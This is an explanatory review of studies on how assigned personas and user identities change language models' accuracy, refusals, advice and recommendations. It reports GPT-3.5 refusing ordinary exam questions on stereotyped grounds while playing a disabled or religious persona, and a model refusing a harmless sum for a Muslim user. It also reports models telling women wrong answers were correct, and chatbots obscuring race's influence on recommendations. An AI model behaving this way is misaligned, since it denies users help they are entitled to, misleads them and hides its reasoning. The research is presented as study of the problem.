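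Three annotators checked every persona for offensive content and flagged just over 2%, but they didn't flag the wife's persona. A model trained on the data then exaggerated the imbalance. When the only gendered words in the real reply were female, nearly 78% of the model's gendered words were male. After a character called Abigail gave her name, the model replied that it was also called Abigail and was the king.

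Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They copied every conversation that contained gendered words and swapped the words, so that "grandmother" became "grandfather". This is cheap, but it can produce ungrammatical sentences and depends on the word list being complete.
- They paid people to rewrite personas for the other gender, invent new characters and hold new conversations, which added 2,629 personas and 507 dialogues. Even with instructions to be diverse and avoid stereotypes, the writers invented three times as many men as women, so the researchers discarded the new men.
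- They labelled each training reply according to whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither. The model learned what the labels meant, and a developer could then choose one when the model was in use.

The combination worked best. A classifier marked 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 13.0% for the human replies. In a separate comparison, with the label set to "neither", people found it harder to guess the speaker's gender but found the conversations just as engaging. Engagement matters here because a model could also avoid gendered language by becoming bland.

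These methods control only how often gendered words appear. A dataset with equal numbers of kings and queens can still contain stereotypes, such as a queen who spends her days on embroidery. The word lists also left out some old-fashioned insults for women that were common in LIGHT.

Developers who can't retrain a model can check its replies before sending them. In a small trial, *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* reran the 1,000 prompts that had produced Qwen's most toxic replies, with a second model reviewing each new answer and requesting changes. Toxicity fell substantially, but rerunning the prompts would have lowered the scores somewhat even without the review, because the researchers had selected the most extreme replies and Qwen chooses its words partly at random. Rerunning the prompts without the reviewer would show how much of the improvement was due to the review.

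## Whether an assigned identity changes how well the model reasons

A persona can make a model's replies less accurate while they remain polite, so a toxicity test won't detect the problem. For example, a model might get more chemistry questions wrong when playing a religious person than when playing an atheist. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this effect, and found severe drops in accuracy in GPT-3.5. Later studies, with newer models and often plainer prompts, have mostly found small differences in accuracy between groups, though personas made larger differences in a card game, group discussions and salary advice.

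### Nineteen identities and 4,200 questions

The 19 personas covered disability, religion, race, gender and politics, and included "a physically-disabled person", "an Atheist person" and "a Barack Obama Supporter". The questions came from 24 datasets, and none of the identities is a reason to do worse on any of them. Twenty-two of the datasets were exam subjects from MMLU, such as law and college physics. The other two tested reasoning about sports and writing short Python programs.

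Gupta and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, using three different instructions:

- be the persona, and "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona"
- adopt the identity, and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity"
- take the role, while "staying true to the characteristics and attributes of this role".

Every GPT-3.5 score is an average of nine runs, three for each of three instructions. The main baseline was the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

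With GPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did significantly worse than the human baseline on at least one dataset. The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower than the able-bodied one on average, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. Drops are relative, so a fall from 60% correct to 40% counts as a 33% drop. The table shows the largest drop for five pairs of personas.

| Higher-scoring persona | Lower-scoring persona | Largest drop | Subject |
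|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | Physically disabled | 62.5% | high-school world history |
| Atheist | Religious | 56.4% | college physics |
| Obama supporter | Trump supporter | 48.6% | Python programming |
| Jewish | Christian | 26.4% | college maths |
| Lifelong Democrat | Lifelong Republican | 16.7% | law |

The 80% figure is based on a lenient criterion, because a persona needs a significant drop on only one of 24 datasets to count. If each dataset had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, a persona with no real effect would still show at least one about 46% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁴). The results for the disabled and religious personas are much more secure, since both averaged at least 35% below the human baseline and did worse on most datasets. The man, woman and Caucasian personas had no significant drop in overall accuracy.

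Gupta and colleagues tested three more models on 12 of the personas, with a single instruction and a single run. In Llama 2 70B, 10 of the 12 scored significantly below the human baseline. The November 2023 update of GPT-3.5 showed larger gaps than the June version in the main study. GPT-4-Turbo did best, but five of its 12 personas (42%) still differed significantly from the baseline in overall accuracy: the disabled, religious and atheist personas and the supporters of Trump and Obama. Its gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas was far smaller than GPT-3.5's. Newer models have since replaced all four.

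### Refusals and silent errors

Many of the wrong answers were refusals that cited the assigned identity. Playing a physically disabled person, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was "unable to perform mathematical calculations". Playing an African person, it refused to answer a question about computer memory on the grounds that its expertise lay in "culture, history, and traditions". Yet when Gupta and colleagues asked the model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered that it does not.

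Such refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, 49% of the religious persona's and 35% of the atheist's. For the personas based on race, gender or politics, the share was under 11%. A refusal counts as a wrong answer here but as a pass in most tests of harmful replies, so refusing can make a persona look both safer and less competent.

The remaining errors are harder for a user to notice, because the model answers normally but gets the question wrong. To isolate them, Gupta and colleagues compared two personas only on questions the model had answered under both. Comparing accuracy on all the questions the model answered under each persona would not work, because the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

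Suppose there are 100 questions, 30 of them hard. Persona A answers all of them and gets 15 of the hard ones and 56 of the other 70 right. Persona B refuses the hard ones and gets 49 of the other 70 right. Accuracy on answered questions is nearly equal, at 71% for A and 70% for B. But on the 70 questions that both answered, A scores 80% and B scores 70%, so B makes more silent errors on those questions.

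For pairs with many refusals, the gaps shrank on the shared questions, but some large gaps remained. On college maths, for example, the Trump supporter still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter. This figure is uncertain because the dataset has only 99 questions, and the analysis used one run per persona and included up to 120 comparisons (five pairs on 24 datasets). If the Obama supporter got 40% right, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, which chance could produce somewhere among so many comparisons. The refusals are better evidence of stereotyping because their text gives the stereotype as the reason for refusing.

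### Did the instructions ask for worse answers?

One objection is that the model was only following instructions. Telling it to mirror a persona's "knowledge and abilities" seems to invite it to estimate how much that person knows. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that models often became less accurate when playing a layperson, a young child or a toddler. A user who assigns a toddler persona arguably wants this.

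But only one of the three instructions mentions knowledge or abilities, and the gaps appeared without it. The results for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 all come from the "adopt the identity" instruction. With the "take the role" instruction, GPT-3.5's disabled persona scored 26% to 71% below the able-bodied one on four subjects. The baseline persona, "a human", received the same three instructions and lost no significant accuracy, so the wording alone doesn't lower scores, and the model must have assumed that a disabled person knows less history than "a human" does.

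The objection is still partly right. All three instructions require the model to stay in character, and such forceful wording probably makes it more likely to treat the identity as relevant. One of the three, which Gupta and colleagues don't identify, raised the disabled persona's average drop from 40% to 53%. They considered ten wordings, including a bare "You are {persona}", but didn't use that one in the experiments. Their results therefore show how GPT-3.5 behaved when firmly instructed to stay in character, and may overstate the effect of a short persona prompt.

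Adding detail to a persona sometimes raised the model's score. The model scored higher as a physically disabled man than as a physically disabled person, but lower than as a man. It also scored higher as a persona that was both disabled and religious than with either identity alone, each of which caused a large drop. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when one identity would reduce the model's confidence on a question, the other can counteract the effect.

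### Twelve attempts at a fix

Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps by adding 12 different instructions to the "take the role" prompt. The table gives the drop for the lower-scoring persona of each pair, averaged over four subjects. Several rows have more than one figure because the researchers tried more than one wording.

| Added to the prompt | Disabled, compared with able-bodied | Religious, compared with atheist |
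|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse | 48%, 26% | 51%, 46% |
| Do your best within the role | 39%, 51% | 83%, 71% |
| Avoid stereotypes | 35%, 33% | 40%, 44% |
| This role is as able as any human | 25%, 25% | 54%, 59% |
| This role is an expert (subject not named) | 48%, 26%, 50% | 64%, 74%, 20% |
| A relevant profession | 6% | 1% |

The researchers concluded that the general instructions had little or no effect. On average, however, telling the model that the role was as able as any human nearly halved the disability gap, though it had no effect on the religious gap. None of the general wordings came close to closing both gaps. Asking the model to do its best made the religious gap much worse, perhaps because both versions of that request also told it to stay within the limits of the role.

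Adding a relevant profession to the persona worked, for example "a physically disabled historian" for history questions and "a physically disabled lawyer" for law. But someone has to know the subject in advance, and in an ordinary conversation the subject keeps changing. Some requests also have no obvious profession, such as Gupta and colleagues' example of a poem that explains magnetism to a five-year-old.

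This remedy restores accuracy lost to the assigned identity rather than making the model smarter. Basil and colleagues found that expert personas don't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowers it. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks and got a similar result. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. But when Gemma 2 27B played a specialist in a very narrow field, it did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

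### Newer models and a plainer prompt

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment, including its disability and religion personas, on the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up on exam questions is *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, by Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B personas based on sex, ethnicity or migrant status, using short prompts such as "You are a female". Each model then answered 1,800 MMLU questions from 18 subjects.

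Of 720 pairs of scores, only five differed significantly, and only two still did after correction for the number of comparisons. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce as many as 36 significant differences. The scores don't follow stereotypes either. On high-school maths, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest with the refugee persona (29%) and lowest with the man persona (20%), while Qwen 2.5 Plus scored between 65% and 68% with every persona.

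Newer models may still have the problem Gupta and colleagues found. Sorokovikova and colleagues didn't test disability or religion, which had produced the largest drops, and in the earlier study GPT-3.5 also showed no significant overall drop as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person. They also asked only for the letter of the answer, so the model couldn't write out reasoning about its identity or explain a refusal. The better result could be due to any of these differences or to the models themselves.

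In their other two tasks, the identity belonged to the user. In the first, the models judged whether the user's answer to an exam question was correct. Where they treated men and women significantly differently, they more often told women that they were right, even when the women were wrong. This doesn't help a student whose mistake goes uncorrected. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to agree more readily with groups that usually face bias.

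The second task asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The researchers varied the field and seniority and repeated each request 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 (27.8%) were significant, far more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and they mostly suggested lower salaries to refugees. The researchers then combined the identities with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because the researchers chose these personas based on the earlier results, the second test shows how far the differences can add up but does not independently confirm them.

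Two studies from 2026 also found that personas had little consistent effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B answer commonsense questions as people of different races, sexes and ages. No persona raised a model's score by more than 1.5 percentage points over its score without one. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues) tested eight models with ten personas, such as a married woman or a professor from a particular Nigerian state. On average, the personas raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 1.6 points and changed GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.3, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's.

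The largest drop in the Igbo study, 8.5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, may be partly due to a technical fault. The model often used up its word limit on reasoning before it gave an answer. Three-fifths of its responses were empty, and the researchers counted them as wrong.

### A favourite colour can lower the score

A drop in accuracy under a demographic persona looks like a stereotype at work, but details with no stereotype attached can cause one too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told their models things like "Your favorite color is green" or gave them a name, such as Gustavo or Fatima. They compared the worst-scoring of these irrelevant personas with no persona at all:

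robustness = lowest score with an irrelevant persona − score with no persona

A perfectly robust model would perform no worse with any of the personas. All nine models often did significantly worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. The study scores each model on its worst result across several personas, which exaggerates the typical effect, but a drop of 30 points is too large to be due to chance on tasks with hundreds of questions. The study's mitigation strategies, such as adding instructions to ignore persona details, worked only for the largest models.

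Small changes in a test can also change which persona performs best. *Persona Non Grata*, published in July 2026, covers 41 personas and five small Llama and Qwen models. The researchers combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three levels of randomness into 48 versions of the same test. The best and worst personas differed between versions, even though each version was a reasonable test.

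Similar averages can hide a lot of this instability. The researchers therefore also measured how far the sets of correctly answered questions overlapped:

instability = 1 − (questions right in every version / questions right in at least one)

Suppose a persona gets 60 questions right in each of two versions, but only 45 of these are the same in both. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but it got 75 different questions right at least once, so the instability is 1 − 45/75 = 0.4. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between versions on average, but the instability was 0.58. The measure is strict, because a single wrong answer in 48 attempts is enough to make a question count as unstable.

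The form of the question affected results more than the wording of the persona or randomness did. The shortest persona instruction gave the most stable results, and the least stable instructions appear to have been two of Gupta and colleagues' own, the ones about "knowledge and abilities" and "the nature of this identity". This instability makes the smaller differences they found, such as the one between the Jewish and Christian personas, harder to trust. It is a less convincing explanation for the disabled persona's results, which were poor on nearly every dataset across nine runs and came with refusals in which the model mentioned the disability.

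### Agents that play cards and do housework

Personas might matter more when a model carries out a series of actions, since an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested three models with 23 personas on five kinds of task. Scores for operating a computer and querying a database usually moved by only 2 to 5 points, but scores in a competitive card game changed much more.

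| Card game score | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Cao and colleagues see signs of human stereotypes in these results, but the table offers only limited support. For example, the White persona scored highest of the personas with DeepSeek and lowest with Qwen. Across the models, 17 of the 18 scores with a persona are lower than the score without one. Some of this drop may come from how the researchers assigned personas. They began each task with a short exchange in which the model accepted its role, and they left this exchange out of the baseline. A neutral persona such as "a human", which Gupta and colleagues used, could have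 shown whether the exchange itself lowered scores.

The household results are weaker still. GPT-4o mini completed 52% of simulated chores without a persona, about 46% as a man and about 56% as a woman, a difference the researchers link to stereotypes about housework. Their scores for racial personas on these chores are all multiples of 2 percentage points, which suggests there were only 50 chores. If so, the model failed only three more chores as a man than it did without a persona.

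### Whose answer the group adopts

Even if every persona reasons equally well alone, a group of models may give some members' answers more weight. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the "knowledge and abilities" instruction. When the models worked alone on graduate-level science questions, the best and worst personas within the gender and race groups differed in accuracy by only 2.2 to 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 was unusual in that its accuracy with a gender persona differed from its accuracy without one by 18 points on average, although the gender personas all scored within 4.4 points of one another.

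The researchers then paired two copies of a model, gave one a persona and had them exchange answers written in advance. The text stayed the same whichever persona it was attributed to, so any change in its influence had to come from the persona label. In the first task, the copies started with different answers to a science question, one right and one wrong. In the second, one copy tried to change the other's position on an issue such as whether police officers should wear body cameras. The table shows how often a model without a persona changed its position in the second task.

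| Persona of the persuader | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |

Li and colleagues interpret this as distrust of advantaged groups and compare it with people's distrust of elites. The first row may instead reflect the tendency to treat White people as the default, since the models treated a White persuader much like one with no persona and were more easily persuaded by everyone else. The gender pattern was less consistent. Men were usually less persuasive than women, but on the science questions DeepSeek-V3 deferred to men most often (55.2%) and to women least often (52.6%).

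When both copies had personas, they usually agreed more readily with a copy that had the same persona. In the persuasion task, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave way to a persuader of the same race 46% of the time, compared with 34% across all pairs. Longer discussions and larger groups didn't remove these differences. With more persuaders, the gap between how often Gemini's Black personas persuaded White ones and how often White personas persuaded Black ones grew from 10 to 27 percentage points.

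These preferences can make the group's answer wrong. In GPT-4o's discussions of science questions, final accuracy was 10% higher when the Black personas started with the correct answer and the White personas with the wrong one than when the roles were reversed. Testing each persona's accuracy separately would not have revealed this difference.

### Carrying a result over to another model

Developers replace models every few months, so a test of one model is more useful if its results also apply to the next. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues examined whether they do, using seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and a version with further training. The questions concerned opinions, decisions and social judgments, so the study measured how personas change a model's choices, not how well it reasons.

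For a choice between answers A and B, they defined the effect of changing one attribute as

effect = log(p(A)/p(B)) with the first value − log(p(A)/p(B)) with the second

If a model picks A 80% of the time as a risk-taker and 50% of the time as a cautious person, the effect is the difference in log-odds, log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39. The study compared these effects before and after training for 57 attributes on three kinds of question, 171 combinations in all.

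Training can strengthen some persona effects while weakening others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 effects, but differences between gender personas shrank on all three kinds of question. Someone who tested only gender would have concluded that the training had made the model less sensitive to personas.

Zhou and colleagues next tried to predict the changes in one pair of models from the pattern of changes in another. They compared these predictions with a baseline that applied the same multiplier to every attribute, fitted to the pair being predicted. Even after they adjusted its overall strength, the pattern from the other pair predicted worse than the baseline in 40 of 42 attempts, and significantly worse in 29. With a more flexible adjustment, its predictions were no longer significantly worse, but they were not significantly better either. Knowing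 which attributes mattered more after training in one model was therefore little help in predicting the changes in another.

Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem within the same models. In all six pairs tested, new measurements predicted the effects significantly better than the old pattern did after its strength was adjusted. Changing only the examples in the prompt was often less disruptive. After a prompt changed, updating the estimates with 64 questions per attribute typically gave better predictions than reusing the old estimates. With 57 attributes to vary, the update took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models.

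## Whether the system treats users differently when it knows who they are

The last few sections mostly covered the identities of characters the model was playing. Few people give a chatbot a character, but most tell it something about themselves. A user profile probably matters more for an assistant than it did in PersonaChat, because people ask assistants for help with their own lives.

### How a profile reaches the model

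Users can state facts about themselves in a message ("I'm 60 and I've just retired"), and the system can save those facts and add them to later conversations. It may learn a user's name in either way, or from a résumé that the user wants revised. Writing style also reveals something about users, since dialect and phrasing differ between groups.

When Eloundou and colleagues published OpenAI's study of ChatGPT in 2024, the app's Memory feature saved facts from conversations, and Custom Instructions let users describe themselves. Either way, the model receives this profile as text along with the question. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats, and the name was the most common single memory.

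Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, give an example in which only the user profile changes. Kevin has been in his job for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion. The model must choose the emotion he is most likely to feel, and the correct answer is joy. It answers "pride" when its memory contains the profile of a wealthy, well-connected user, and "relief" when the profile describes a user who faces hardship. The profile is irrelevant to the question because Kevin isn't the user.

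Both users here get worse service because both get a wrong answer. A refusal is also worse service. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) gives an example in which a model attempts a sum about the profit from renovating and selling a house, but refuses when told that the user is Muslim, on the grounds that the sale would be illegal. Other differences are welcome or don't matter. Someone who asks for a budget suited to a single parent wants the profile to change the answer, and two people who get different film suggestions may be equally happy with them.

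A single pair of answers proves little, though, because a chatbot can give two different answers to the same person.

### Names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues dealt with this randomness by counting stereotypes in both directions. They took the first messages of 1.1 million real chats, mostly from late 2023, and generated new answers under names typical of men or women and of four racial groups. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being told which name each one was for. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. The score is

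net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If men and women each get education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man. Another quarter will do the opposite, so the net rate is zero. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the rates are 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the net rate is 20%. (These percentages are illustrative.)

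Across random English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of answers, including their accuracy and clarity.

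This is good evidence that a first name alone rarely made ChatGPT's answers more stereotyped. The finding about quality is less secure because it rests on GPT-4o's ratings of GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company. Those ratings were averaged over a random mix of chats, which could hide a gap confined to one kind of task. GPT-4o's stereotype ratings agreed well with people's for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly for comparisons of Hispanic and White names (0.34). The experiment changed only the name, so every user wrote in exactly the same way.

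The route mattered as well. The same kinds of names produced about twice as many gender stereotypes through Memory as through Custom Instructions.

### Stored profiles and emotional judgement

Fang and colleagues wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles, changing the person's demographics, family background, connections and assets. They then gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding with each profile in memory. They had removed nine of the test's 42 questions because reviewers thought the right answer might depend on a person's background.

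Both kinds of profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, lowering it in ten and raising it in GPT-OSS 20B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 15 models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
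| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

The six models that scored highest without a profile all did significantly better with advantaged users than with disadvantaged ones, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged users. But for some models, having a profile affected the score much more than which profile it was. Llama 3.2's score fell about 20 points with an advantaged profile and less than 3 points further with a disadvantaged one. Much of the harm seems to come from the profile distracting the model, which affects everyone who has memory switched on. Several models often gave the profile too much weight in their written reasoning, which fits this explanation.

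With only 33 questions left, each is worth 3 points, so a few unusual ones could account for a good part of these gaps.

A second experiment used 81 shorter profiles that combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Several models were less accurate when the user was Muslim, non-binary or over 65, but the pattern varied between models. DeepSeek-R1 did better with Christian users than Muslim ones and better with older users, while Qwen3 4B did worse with older users and much better with Muslim and non-binary ones. Fang and colleagues also reworded a related test as requests for advice, such as what to do about feeling anxious before a presentation. Claude 3.7 chose significantly worse advice for women and non-binary users than for men. None of these models is a current leading model.

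### Recommendations nobody asked to have tailored

There is no answer key for where to live or study, so Kantharuban and colleagues measured whom the recommended places already serve. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some users stated their race and asked the chatbot to keep it in mind. Others only mentioned something associated with a racial group, or wrote in a dialect associated with one. For each list of recommendations, the researchers calculated

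mean share = (1/n) Σᵢ (people of the user's race in place i / all people in place i)

If a system suggests three neighbourhoods to a Black user, and their residents are 50%, 30% and 10% Black, the mean Black share is 30%. The test is whether this mean is higher than the mean for a user who gave no sign of race.

Stating a race strongly raised the share for Asian, Black and Hispanic users, who had arguably asked for this. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with a race also raised it consistently, though less, and these users had not asked for it. Dialect had a very small effect that was only sometimes significant. When asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots tended to give replies that obscured its influence.

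Dialect affected how the chatbots described the places. All the students expressed the same worry about cost, but the chatbots emphasized part-time work more for Black students and lenient admissions more for Hispanic students. In the neighbourhood task, they stressed buses and subways to Black users and car access to Asian users.

Tailoring could be poor even when users asked for it. For users who said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B chose from so few neighbourhoods that they contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

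### Usefulness and safety together

How readily a model helps can also depend on who is asking. Vijjini and colleagues told models that the user had one of 31 identities, covering disability, religion, race, gender, politics, age and sexuality. They measured usefulness by accuracy on school-level exam questions and safety by the share of harmful requests the model refused.

The researchers first had to stop the models from adopting the user's identity as their own. When told that the user was a senior citizen, one model began its answer with "Let's see, my dear". A model that makes this mistake treats the user profile as its own persona, and may then do worse at maths for the reasons discussed in the previous section. When the system prompt was only "I am" followed by the identity, models made the mistake in 77% of checks. Putting "You are a helpful assistant" first reduced the rate to zero,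 so the main experiments used this wording.

The bias score is the typical distance between one user's results and the average user's:

bias = √( (1/n) Σᵤ ‖f(u) − μ‖² )

Here f(u) is the pair of scores for user u, and μ is the average pair. If three users get the same safety score but accuracies of 70, 72 and 74, the bias is √(8/3), or about 1.63. The open models scored between 1.63 and 4.76. Chance inflates both this score and the harmful difference score for personas, and neither score shows which groups are treated worse.

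The effects of users' identities didn't follow a consistent hierarchy. Every identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, while identities tended to raise GPT-4o's. In GPT-3.5, "man", "straight" and "African" were among the lowest-scoring identities in their categories. Models usually refused harmful requests at a higher rate when the user was a minor. The score counts this as bias, although most people would want that caution, since one of the test requests is for a dirty joke. Models tended to refuse harmful requests at a lower rate when the user was non-binary, which is harder to justify.

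### The same request in different words

Every user has a writing style, even though most never state their identity. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists associate with women: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct. A request to "compose an email" about a review might become "Let's compose an email together".

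The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. Replies to the woman-associated requests were generally easier to read, less formal and made up of shorter words. The effect was clearest for emails and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. Mistral showed few significant differences outside emails. Word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, although the paper's summary describes the replies to woman-associated requests as shorter.

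Matching the user's style seems to explain at most part of the difference. In GPT-4, the complexity of the request explained no more than 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. The woman-associated requests also contained far more politeness markers, yet the replies to them were no more polite. Some of the difference may come from the task instead. "Let's compose an email together" is a request for a collaborative draft, and a model may respond to it the same way whoever makes it.

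Plainer replies may not be worse, since many workplace emails would benefit from shorter words. In *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), Van Koevering says that an AI judge usually rated the replies to the man-associated requests as more authoritative and competent, but human colleagues' opinions would be better evidence.

The rewritten requests probably exaggerate the effect on a typical woman too. In the chat collection the researchers used, hedges appear in only about 5% of real requests and tag questions in under 1%, but the rewriting put several such features into one message. The models are also old. Still, the change of style had an effect in the same experiment, while adding a typical man's or woman's name as the sign-off had virtually none, so a test based on names alone would have missed the effect of style.

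### When the cue decides the result

Researchers usually signal a user's group in one way, such as with a name, and then draw conclusions about how a model treats that group. Two papers from January 2026 tested whether a different signal would lead to the same conclusions, and often it didn't.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender. They then signalled that the user was Black or White, or male or female, through

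- a stored name, such as "User name is Tyrone"
- a stored label, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- for race, a translation of the question into African American English.

The type of cue used to signal a user's race mattered more than the racial group it signalled. For each question, a cue's effect was measured as the shift from the answer the model gave without any cue. When the type of cue was the same, the shifts for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When different types of cue signalled the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66.

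Three tasks and three models gave nine comparisons each for race and gender. In eight of the nine for each, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which group did better, by more than the margin of error. A researcher who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

These figures may make the results look more inconsistent than they are. With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can fall outside the margin of error, so two cues can "reverse" even when the groups are nearly level under both. Names and earlier conversations usually produced only small differences between groups.

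Part of the explanation is that models don't reliably identify the user's group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users labelled Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with a typically Black name, depending on the list of names. From dialect, it identified about 10%. Wording can also affect an answer without any guess about race. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in OLMo than in either of the other models. Reading difficulty alone helped to predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

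Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six cues to a user's identity on seven models, using over 10 million responses. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons, covering gender, race and age on eight tasks that included medical claims, moral judgements and essays on political issues. Responses differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 comparisons when users stated their identity in the message, in nine when the cue was a real person's chat history, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt.

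Weeber and colleagues consider chat histories the most realistic of their cues, so studies in which users state their identity may overestimate bias in ordinary use. They suggest that models treat a stated identity as a request to tailor the answer. That is a reasonable way to read "I am 70, should I see a doctor?", but it doesn't excuse a less accurate answer about a medical claim. There were only five chat histories for each group, though, and the researchers didn't control the topics, so some of the nine differences may come from what those users happened to discuss.

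The paper also reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, much higher than those from Tonneau and colleagues, but the two studies correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, and a question with an obvious answer gets that answer under every cue. Tonneau and colleagues compared only the changes that each cue caused.

These results help to explain why the earlier studies disagree. OpenAI found very little bias when it tested names, which are a weak cue. Vijjini and colleagues found a good deal with stated identities, a strong cue, as did the study in the previous section that found gaps in salary advice. Implicit cues can matter too, since writing style had a clear effect in the Johns Hopkins experiment, as did dialect in Tonneau and colleagues' data.

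Both papers recommend testing several cues, including ones that real users give. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each cue's result separately and checking what else the cue changes, such as length or reading difficulty. This challenge mainly casts doubt on broad claims that a model is biased against a group. A narrower claim, such as that storing a certain kind of profile lowers accuracy, can still be true and is often what a developer needs to know.

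### Real accounts

Even tests with many cues usually run on a model without a real user's history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, divided equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants pasted 13 fixed questions into their own accounts and returned the answers. The researchers also asked the same models the questions directly, with no memory.

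The answers from real accounts varied much more. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without memory but 35% in people's accounts. On one medical exam question, real accounts produced all four possible answers. The researchers had picked exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this doesn't show how often memory changes a factual answer. Some of the variation may also come from other differences between the apps and direct access, such as the apps' instructions.

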